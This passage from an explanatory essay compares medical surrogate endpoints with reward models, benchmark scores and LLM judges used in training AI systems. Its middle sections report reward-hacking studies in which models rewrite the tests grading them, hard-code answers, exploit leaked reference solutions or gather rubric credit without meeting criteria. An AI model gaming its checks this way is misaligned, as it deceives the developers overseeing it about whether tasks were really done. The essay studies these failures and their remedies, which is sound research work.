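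The proof can fail when the developer pools different prompts. Suppose half the answers to easy prompts score high, but only 1% of the answers to hard prompts do. High-scoring answers are correct 90% of the time on easy prompts and 50% of the time on hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts and one answer to each, 89% of high-scoring answers are correct. With best-of-100, the figure drops to 74% because a much larger share of the high-scoring answers come from hard prompts.

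To estimate how much T should rise, suppose that S = T + error, where T and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). S then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal averages 1.77, so best-of-16 raises S by 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. T and the error contribute equally to S on average, so the expected T at any score is S/2. T therefore rises by about 1.25, and the other half of the rise in S is error favored by the selection. In this model T never starts to fall, however large N is, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must explain the fall they observed.

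Expected T may drop at very high scores. In an invented example, 89% of answers are ordinary, score 1 and satisfy half of users. Another 10% are good, score 2 and satisfy 90%. The last 1% exploit a flaw in the reward model, score 3 and satisfy 20%.

| N | Average S | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 54% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 62% |
| 16 | 1.99 | 73% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 20% |

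The fourth condition holds in every row because each kind of answer always satisfies the same share of users. T still falls because a growing share of the selected answers have the flaw.

Heavy-tailed error, which is occasionally enormous, can also make T start to fall. Suppose T is still standard normal, but the probability of an error falls only with the square of its size. An answer with S = 20 might combine a T of 4 with an error of 16, or a T of 0 with an error of 20. A T near 4 is about 3,000 times rarer than a T near 0, while an error near 16 is only 1.6 times as common as one near 20. The high score is therefore almost certainly due to error, and the expected T is about 0.1, compared with 10 if the error were normal. As N grows, T rises at first and then falls back towards its starting average.

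Independent error can eliminate the benefit of best-of-N, but it can't make the result worse than a single sample. For any given error, a better answer has a higher S, so it is more likely to be selected. The result can be worse than a single sample, as in the last two rows of the table, only if errors are larger for bad answers.

### How reinforcement learning can break the condition

Like best-of-N, an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't change the distribution of T given S for a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues give the policy it would produce, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(S/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same score are therefore still equally likely relative to each other as before.

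Actual training adjusts a model's parameters, and each adjustment affects many answers at once. Suppose half the answers that score 8 are careful and satisfy 90% of users, while the other half bluff and satisfy 30%, for an average of 60%. If bluffing is easier to learn, or if it earns reward on other prompts, training may change the mix to 80% bluffs. Answers that score 8 then satisfy only 42% of users. The reward model gives both kinds of answer the same score, so training has affected T by a path that bypasses S, as the antiarrhythmic drugs did.

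The 2022 experiment offers weak evidence that the fourth condition failed. At the same average proxy score, reinforcement learning initially produced a lower gold score than best-of-N, but it later reached a higher peak. Averages can't prove the failure, since the two methods may have spread their scores differently.

Programming gives clearer evidence, because tests can serve as S and correctness can sometimes be checked exactly. In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model must combine several given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can edit a second file, which contains the test. S is whether the test passes, and T is whether the arithmetic is right. Passing the test with wrong arithmetic is reward hacking, in which a model obtains the reward without doing the task.

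Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning. Only two learned to hack, and the rest got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then tried fine-tuning models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the test, and 1.2% of these were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on almost no problems at the start of reinforcement learning but on 96% by the end, usually by rewriting the test so that it always passed. At least 96% of its passing answers were therefore wrong. Llama3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning and hardly hacked at all.

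The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues looked only at solutions that passed the visible tests, which amounts to holding S fixed. Another language model flagged 3% of Qwen3-8B's passing solutions as cheating after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The fourth condition fails this nearly direct test, although the flags agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

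Hacking also occurs outside toy problems. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training a general agent on programming tasks whose reference solutions were accidentally accessible to it. In one early run, 43% of the rewarded attempts in one environment had used them. But in *X-Coder* (2026), researchers inspected 700 solutions by hand and found 60 that contained hard-coded sample answers or degenerate guesses, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. Tests that a model cannot see or edit seem to be much better surrogates.

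For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt that a language model checks the response against. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions and used a panel of three stronger models as the reference. For the medical questions with a weak grader, they examined criteria on which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. The grader had awarded the same credit in every case, so the rise also suggests that T given S had changed. Part of the rise may have occurred because the policy satisfied the easy criteria early and left those that are harder to grade.

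With a stronger grader, the share of rejected medical credits stayed between 15% and 21%. Yet judges from the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, and the starting model on 78% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. Rubrics also let an answer miss a critical criterion and recover the points from easy ones (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026). Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models as their reference, so patients or doctors might judge these answers differently.

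### Goodhart's law and the medical failures

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Each has at least a rough medical counterpart.

| Mechanism | What happens | In medicine | In language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high S also chooses favourable errors | Some CAST patients probably qualified partly because their extra beats happened to be few during the run-in | Best-of-16 raises S by 2.5 but T by only 1.25 |
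| Extremal | S and T are related differently at extreme values | Lowering glucose helps until it causes hypoglycaemia | Longer answers are better only up to a point |
| Causal | An intervention changes S without the expected change in T | A blood transfusion lowers HbA1c but not glucose | Padding makes an answer longer but no more informative |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits S | A company reports whichever surrogate flatters its drug | A model rewrites the test that grades it |

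Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so best-of-N sampling can produce both while meeting Prentice's fourth condition. Causal and adversarial effects require a change in how the surrogate S is produced, which reinforcement learning can cause. Gao and colleagues attribute α mainly to regressional effects and β mainly to extremal effects, and they think their models were too weak to produce adversarial effects.

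The comparison with medicine is inexact in places. The deaths in CAST came largely from a toxic effect of the drugs, and "causal" is only the nearest category for that. A drug has no goals, so in medicine the adversary in the adversarial row has to be a person or company. It's also debatable whether a model that rewrites a test belongs in that row, because Khalifa and colleagues argue that reward hacking needs only a loophole, not a hidden agenda. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) warns against diagnosing a mechanism from symptoms alone. A fall in T looks much the same whichever mechanism caused it.

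### Surrogate regret

A developer choosing between reward models needs to know how much a flawed surrogate costs. Xu and colleagues, whose work on treatment decisions appeared earlier, define surrogate regret as:

regret = average T when choosing by T − average T when choosing by S

Only cases where the two choices differ contribute to the regret. In their example, a treatment raises S but lowers T by 1 in everyone. Choosing by S means treating everyone, so the regret is 1.

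Xu and colleagues also compare the surrogate with no treatment and with random choice. In the earlier example of a clinic that can treat only half its patients, choosing by T would raise T by an average of 1.5 over all patients, and choosing by S raises it by 0.5, so the regret is 1. Choosing by S is better than treating nobody but worse than treating a random half. Their method can estimate these quantities even if S and T come from different groups of patients, provided that both groups represent the same population and researchers have recorded the characteristics that influenced treatment. A developer could similarly combine a small study of users with a much larger set of automatic scores.

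For best-of-16 in the normal example, choosing by T would raise T by 1.77, so the regret is about 0.5. The same calculation applies to deciding when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain, but the training score was still at or near its maximum. A developer who picked the version with the highest S would have lost that quarter.

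### Optimising a surrogate in medicine

Medicine has counterparts to this process. A company that screens many compounds for their effect on a marker and develops the best one does something close to best-of-N. The intensive arm of ACCORD was more like reinforcement learning, since doctors repeatedly measured HbA1c and adjusted the drugs to bring the patient to the target.

A doctor, though, chooses from a short list of drugs whose other effects are partly known, whereas reinforcement learning can lead to any text the model can write. This especially weakens the meta-analytic approach, because a relation between effects on S and effects on T that held for ordinary changes to a model may not hold for changes an algorithm found by searching for high S.

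### Remedies

The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

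Early stopping works if the developer knows when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Aouad and colleagues' formula partly addresses this problem, because it implies that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But p is unknown in practice, so a developer still has to measure T during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one way to do this. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge both grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar questions, and a widening gap between their grades is a warning.

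Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy answer, and calculated how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. This result is promising, but they trained each configuration only once.

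Developers can also collect fresh labels on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curve that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They did not run this experiment, and the calculation assumes α and β stay constant across rounds. Fresh labels would not recover the gold score lost to regressional error, which is part of α.

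Other remedies change the reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training and describes a method that drops a random subset of criteria at every step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice.

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on the model that hacked most, and all of them kept hacking below 20%. A strict instruction not to edit the tests also reduced correct answers to zero, and with a milder instruction, correct answers settled near 40%. A penalty for detected tampering let correct answers recover, and on HumanEval it cut cheating solutions from 38% to as little as 15%. Removing the hacks, which made up 1.2% of the fine-tuning data, worked best, with almost no hacking and about 78% of answers correct. This required checking T exactly for every example, which is easy for arithmetic but not for medical advice.

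## Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

A developer who needs a reward model can choose among dozens of published ones, and often starts with those that score highest on a benchmark. The intervention (Z) is the choice of reward model, the surrogate (S) is its benchmark score, and the true endpoint (T) is the quality of the policy trained with it. Researchers can apply the meta-analytic approach by treating each reward model as one trial, training a policy with each of many reward models, and checking how well S predicts T.

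A reward model's benchmark score is only loosely comparable to blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. Doctors measure blood pressure in the patients who take the drug, but a benchmark scores a reward model before it is used to train a policy, using answers that other language models wrote. This is closer to testing a compound in a dish, and the reward model's effect may depend on which policy is later trained with it.

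### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model earns a point for scoring the better one higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) was apparently the first paper to validate benchmark scores against the votes of people who had used the policies trained with the reward models.

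Frick and colleagues took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers, and each reward model marked its top-scoring answer as chosen and another, picked at random, as rejected. The researchers then trained nine copies of the same Llama model, one for each reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more probable and rejected answers less probable relative to the starting model. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained copies and three models without this training.

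S came from a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part has 16,038 pairs of answers on which Arena users voted. The other has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the second part.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
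| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 |

The starting model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart, which on the usual Arena scale means users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

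Accuracy on the pairs that users had voted on predicted the Arena score best, with a correlation of about 0.77. Another set of metrics tested whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models in the same order as users did, and these metrics had almost no correlation with the Arena score. A reward model can get that order right while misjudging many individual answers, and training uses the individual judgements. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena score.

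With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. Even this interval is too optimistic, because 0.77 was the highest of many correlations. The analysis of user votes alone had 49 combinations of metric and prompt category. If these were all unrelated to T and to each other, the highest correlation would still typically reach about 0.7 by chance. The combinations overlap heavily, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but 0.77 is probably still an overestimate. The correlation between the checkable answers and the Arena score is more fragile, falling from 0.60 in the table to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

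There are too few reward models, and more votes would hardly help. The Arena scores are accurate to within about 10 points, so sampling error accounts for less than a tenth of their variance.

The negative result for RewardBench is also weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems. Frick and colleagues picked reward models that scored well on it, so the models' S values covered a narrow range, and the benchmark may still separate good reward models from bad ones. Developers had probably also begun to tune their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed more closely for their own reward models than for other developers' models, and suggested such tuning as the explanation.

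### RewardBench 2 in best-of-N and in PPO

That successor, RewardBench 2, has a much larger validation for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models, both published ones and variants they had trained. Each model chose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average result on those benchmarks was 0.87, for a trial-level R² of 0.76. If the reward models were independent, the confidence interval for the correlation would be 0.82 to 0.91. It should be somewhat wider, since many of the models share a base model or training data.

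A strong relation is unsurprising here, because the reward model picks the best of four answers in RewardBench 2 and the best of 16 in best-of-16 sampling. Best-of-N also leaves the policy unchanged and, for a given prompt, meets Prentice's fourth condition. The result may still depend on which model writes the answers. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak one, because stronger models' answers varied too little in quality to distinguish the reward models.

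They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes answers that score better than expected more likely, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
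| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, S varied by 19 points but T by only 1.2, and their correlation was −0.26. A developer could not use any score difference within this range to predict a better policy, so there is no usable surrogate threshold effect. The benchmark did identify the three poor reward models, which Malik and colleagues had trained on data with reversed preferences.

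The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they did badly in PPO. The top scorer, at 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based reward model that scored 55.6 improved it by 6.6. Yet Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is 0.72 over all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor reward models. A researcher who reported only one of these figures could make the benchmark look like either a good surrogate or a harmful one.

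In medical terms, Malik and colleagues validated the benchmark score as a surrogate endpoint for one class of intervention, best-of-N. It failed for another, PPO with a reward model from a different lineage, much as bone density failed as a surrogate in fluoride treatment. Switching benchmarks would not have solved the problem, because RewardBench, PPE and a fourth benchmark ranked the 17 reward models similarly, with correlations between benchmarks of 0.89 to 0.98.

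The cause of the mismatch is uncertain. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, but did not show that this explains the poor PPO results. Their T is a set of benchmarks rather than users' judgements. For each reward model, they also reported only the best version of the policy saved during training. This hides any later decline from over-optimisation, so the nine similar reward models could differ more than they appear to in the table.

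### Accuracy under controlled conditions

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models that differed only in how many of their training labels had been reversed, whereas published reward models differ in many ways at once. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured T, the improvement from training on the proxy as a share of the improvement from training on the standard. Accuracy correlated with T at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO.

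These figures probably overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality. The reward models' main fault was random noise in the labels, and more noise should lower both accuracy (S) and policy quality (T). Even so, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

A simple model shows what accuracy would reveal if independent noise were the only fault. Suppose S = T + error, and both T and the error are normally distributed. If the reward model ranks a share A of random pairs correctly, the fraction of any rise in S that is a real rise in T is:

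real fraction = sin²(π(A − ½))

An accuracy of 65% gives a fraction of 0.21, 75% gives 0.50, and 90% gives 0.90. If reward models followed this curve, accuracy would predict over-optimisation exactly. Wen and colleagues calculated the same curve numerically, but found that several of their reward models were far from it. They suggest that other forms of Goodhart's law contributed, such as a change in the relation between S and T at extreme scores.

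They also found that accuracy predicted T better when measured on five answers per prompt instead of two, for both best-of-N and PPO. For PPO, the most useful test pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one, presumably because a policy in training soon stops producing bad answers. Accuracy on those pairs matters more as training proceeds.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different stages of training. The best language models were trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

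Their evidence is weak because T was itself the score of another set of reward models, which were only 70%, 78% and 71% accurate. The best reward models used in training were about as accurate (69%, 77% and 70%). A policy trained on a moderately accurate reward model may therefore have scored higher on T than the others without being better. For relevance and completeness, though not for factuality, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one did, which is a clue to another explanation.

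### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why variable scores can help. PPO and similar methods, called policy-gradient methods, learn from differences between scores. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each answer, training changes that number at a rate of:

chance of writing the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

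If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, the second factor is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Accuracy does not reflect this, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four answers, and two reward models both use a scale from 0 to 1. The first scores the answers 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, from worst to best, and gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. The second scores the same answers 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0. It puts the best answer first but reverses the order of the other three, so it ranks only half of the six pairs correctly. The best answer scores 0.015 above average with the first reward model and 0.6 above average with the second, so training initially pushes the policy towards the best answer 40 times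 as hard with the second, even though it is less accurate.

Razin and colleagues prove that the policy cannot quickly escape this slow start by speeding up later. The time needed for a given improvement in T is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance in scores among the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long.

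They tested the idea with a policy built on Pythia-2.8B, using a published reward model, ArmoRM, as T. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the order, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. T rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training data, training on one of the less accurate models raised T faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

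After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in T. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on other models' answers. With only six reward models, the confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation is 0.07 to 0.98, and the accuracy correlations are negative partly because of the artificial sixth model. The experiment shows that T can improve slowly under an accurate reward model, but not how often this happens with ordinary reward models.

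High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score for every policy, but T did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best of the four also differed between policies. A reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

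Best-of-N avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small the gaps between its scores. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results.

### Studies from 2026 with more training runs

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports the largest of these experiments, in which four language models were each trained three times with each of 13 reward models (156 runs). ArmoRM again served as T. For each language model, the rank correlation between accuracy and the improvement in T was below 0.4, and for some it was negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so no single result is decisive, but none of the four correlations was strong.

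The same experiment tested a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if every inferior answer scores below the policy's current average. Training pushes the policy away from such answers anyway, so the error should do little damage. This measure usually predicted T better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it led to less regret. But its correlations with T were also below 0.4, and it has to be recalculated for each policy.

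*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, including 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. Training with Qwen3-14B steadily improved a policy, but with RRM-32B the reward kept rising while the policy's results on other tests collapsed. The paper found that RRM-32B more often chose the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. It did so in 37% of its correct choices on RewardBench 2, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B.

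They therefore counted a choice as correct only if the reward model's reasons also matched a reference explanation written by Gemini 3 Pro. This stricter score correlated with the policies' results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But there were only seven policies, and the contrast depends heavily on the one that collapsed. Among the other six, the correlations on HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, are about 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Checking the reasons may be most useful for detecting the occasional reward model that will ruin a policy.

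Other recent papers also found that benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to later results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that, in its training runs, a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to a better policy. It also reports that a reward model with 7 billion parameters encouraged longer answers, while one with 72 billion did not. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Scores on this benchmark had a rank correlation with later results of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Those correlations were better than those of two rival benchmarks but were apparently based on only six reward models.

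### What a proper validation would require

Researchers doing a meta-analysis of reward models would first have to fix the intervention class, meaning the training algorithm, the lineage of the policy and the source of the prompts. Within that class, they would need many reward models of the quality that developers actually choose between, since a few terrible ones can create a high correlation by themselves. They should measure T with data from people, repeat each training run to measure how much T varies by chance, and test their predictions on reward models left out of the analysis.

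If the true correlation were 0.8, researchers would need about 27 reward models for the lower limit of the confidence interval to reach 0.6, and about 75 for it to reach 0.7. Frick and colleagues collected roughly 1,000 votes per policy. Suppose a training run for a small model costs $1,000 and a vote costs $1. Three runs for each of 27 reward models would then cost $81,000, and the votes would add $27,000 if people rated one policy per reward model. The total, about $108,000, is much less than the $2 million that researchers raised to validate bone density. But it would pay for only one intervention class, and runs on the largest models cost far more. A developer could validate the benchmark on small models instead, though they would have to assume that the relation also holds for large ones.

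Until someone does this, a benchmark score is better suited to rejecting poor reward models than to choosing among good ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the data and methods behind a high-scoring reward model and apply them to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the published one. A developer can then briefly train a policy with each of several candidates and ask people to compare the resulting policies.

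## Replacing human ratings with an LLM judge

To compare policies or prompts (Z), developers often use an LLM judge's grade (S) in place of the rating that people would have given (T). Many simply average the grades. A better method, which economists developed for problems such as evaluating job training, uses a small set of human ratings to estimate the human rating that corresponds to each grade.

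### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, consider a researcher with two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records the treatment and some early measures, but not T, which may be years away. The other records the same early measures and T for a different group of people, but not who received the treatment. From the second dataset the researcher estimates the surrogate index, which is the average T among people with given early measures S and background characteristics X:

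f(s, x) = average T when S = s and X = x

The researcher then calculates f for everyone in the experiment and uses it in place of T:

effect on T = average f with treatment − average f without treatment

For example, suppose each extra point on a maths test goes with a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the high school graduation rate, and each extra point on a reading test with a rise of 0.6 percentage points. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 percentage points.

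The method needs three assumptions:

1. Unconfoundedness: among people with the same X, treatment is as good as random.
2. Surrogacy: Prentice's fourth condition holds for S and X together.
3. Comparability: people with the same S and X have the same distribution of T in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues prove that no data of this kind can contradict the three assumptions taken together, because Z and T never appear in the same dataset. Their example is an index based on informative advertisements, where a click is often followed by a purchase. If the index were applied to clickbait, which attracts clicks without creating any interest in the product, it would predict sales that never happen. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error.

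"The Surrogate Index" tests its method on a job-training experiment that followed people at four sites in California for nine years. The test hid the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and hid who had received the training at the other three. An index based on the first six quarters came close to the nine-year effect on employment in Riverside, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the long-term outcome that is unrelated to the early measures. But confirming that six quarters were enough required the nine-year results. The paper therefore proposes a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme, which resembles validating a surrogate for one intervention class.

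Companies have used the method too. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with actual revenue after 18 months. Once the index included more than the first month of data, its estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. In medicine, regulators generally don't accept a trial endpoint that depends on patients' characteristics before treatment, as f does (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, 2026). AI developers face no such rule, so they can include the prompt's subject and difficulty in f.

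### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan adapt the surrogate index to LLM judges. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, uses the fact that a developer can buy a few labels for any new policy right away, whereas an economist may have to wait years for T.

The developer has the judge grade a policy's answers and obtains costly labels for a small share of them, typically 5% to 25%. The developer then fits a curve that predicts the average label from the grade and never slopes downwards. Suppose equal numbers of answers received grades of 6, 7, 8 and 9, and their average labels were 0.40, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.80. The curve cannot fall between 7 and 8, so it assigns both grades the average of their labels, 0.60. If a new policy's answers receive these four grades 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, its estimated quality is 0.66. The developer can also let the curve depend on the length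 of the answer, because judges tend to overrate long ones.

Before trusting the 0.66, the developer audits it by collecting perhaps 50 to 200 labels on the new policy's answers and testing whether the average error is zero:

average error = average of (T − f(S, X)) over the new policy's answers

If 100 labelled answers have an average label of 0.61 but an average prediction of 0.66, the average error is −0.05. With a standard error of 0.02, that error is too large to attribute to chance. The developer should then either fit a new curve for this policy or not report the policy's quality.

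Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with the small model GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The five policies were Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of that model, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to give poor, confusing answers.

The method put 94% of pairs of policies in the right order, averaged over many sample sizes and shares of labelled answers. It reached 99% when it used all the prompts and had labels for 5% of the answers. Accuracy was 91% with raw grades and 92% with the curve without answer length, so most of the improvement came from adjusting for length. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad policy, which should be easy to place last.

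Calibration made a much larger difference to the estimates of each policy's quality. In 50 repetitions, 95% confidence intervals built on raw grades never contained the true value. The raw averages were typically off by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The intervals accounted only for which prompts happened to be sampled, so more prompts would have made them narrower but no more accurate. Calibration cut the typical error by 72%, but intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact still contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Coverage reached about 95% when Landesberg and Narayan refitted the curve on random resamples of the data and corrected for its average error on the labelled answers.

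The audit passed the three ordinary alternatives to the base policy and flagged the unhelpful one, where the average error was −0.31. This was an easy test because the unhelpful policy was built to be bad. In a separate programming experiment, GPT-4o mini graded its own solutions with an average error of −0.065, which is closer to the kind of failure a developer is likely to meet.

The "true" labels in the main test came from GPT-5, which is a surrogate for human judgment. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap model's grades can predict those of an expensive model. If both models overrate confident answers in the same way, the audit will find no error, however much people dislike those answers. Landesberg and Narayan expect companies to use human ratings or business results as T, and the accuracy they report may not hold for those labels.

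### The audit compared with Prentice's condition

Prentice's fourth condition has to hold at every value of S, while the audit requires only that the errors average to zero. Suppose the new policy's low-scoring answers are 0.1 better than the curve predicts and its high-scoring answers, which are equally common, are 0.1 worse. Prentice's condition fails, but the policy correctly passes the audit because the estimate of its average quality is right. The developer would make mistakes, however, by using the same curve to choose which answers to show users. Checking the average error within each of ten score bands would reveal this problem, but it requires more labels.

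Testing one average takes far fewer labels than comparing whole distributions, though a small audit can miss errors that matter. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a developer can measure the average error to within about 0.055 with 50 labels and 0.028 with 200. Two versions of a model may differ in quality by less than that. Measuring the average error to within 0.01 would take about 1,500 labels for each policy.

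The curve can also be wrong when the judge hasn't changed but the share of good answers has. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of all answers are good, 73% of the approved answers are good, but if only a fifth are good, 40% of the approved answers are. In another of Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, about 51% of the test cases were positive. When they fitted the curve on data with only 30% positive cases, their estimates were too low by 0.14. Another method, which estimates how often the judge errs on good and on bad answers, was almost unaffected, but it was much less precise when the fitting and test data matched.

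### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on what a judge can save if the developer makes no assumption about its bias. In their setting each answer is either right or wrong, and so is the judge's verdict on it. The developer can combine many verdicts with a few true labels:

estimate = average verdict on unlabelled answers + average of (true label − verdict) on labelled answers

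The second term removes the judge's bias. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels, the best weighting of judge and labels makes each label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, however many verdicts the developer collects. No other unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels can do better. The main theorem then limits ρ:

if 0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the true labels ≤ model's true score, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

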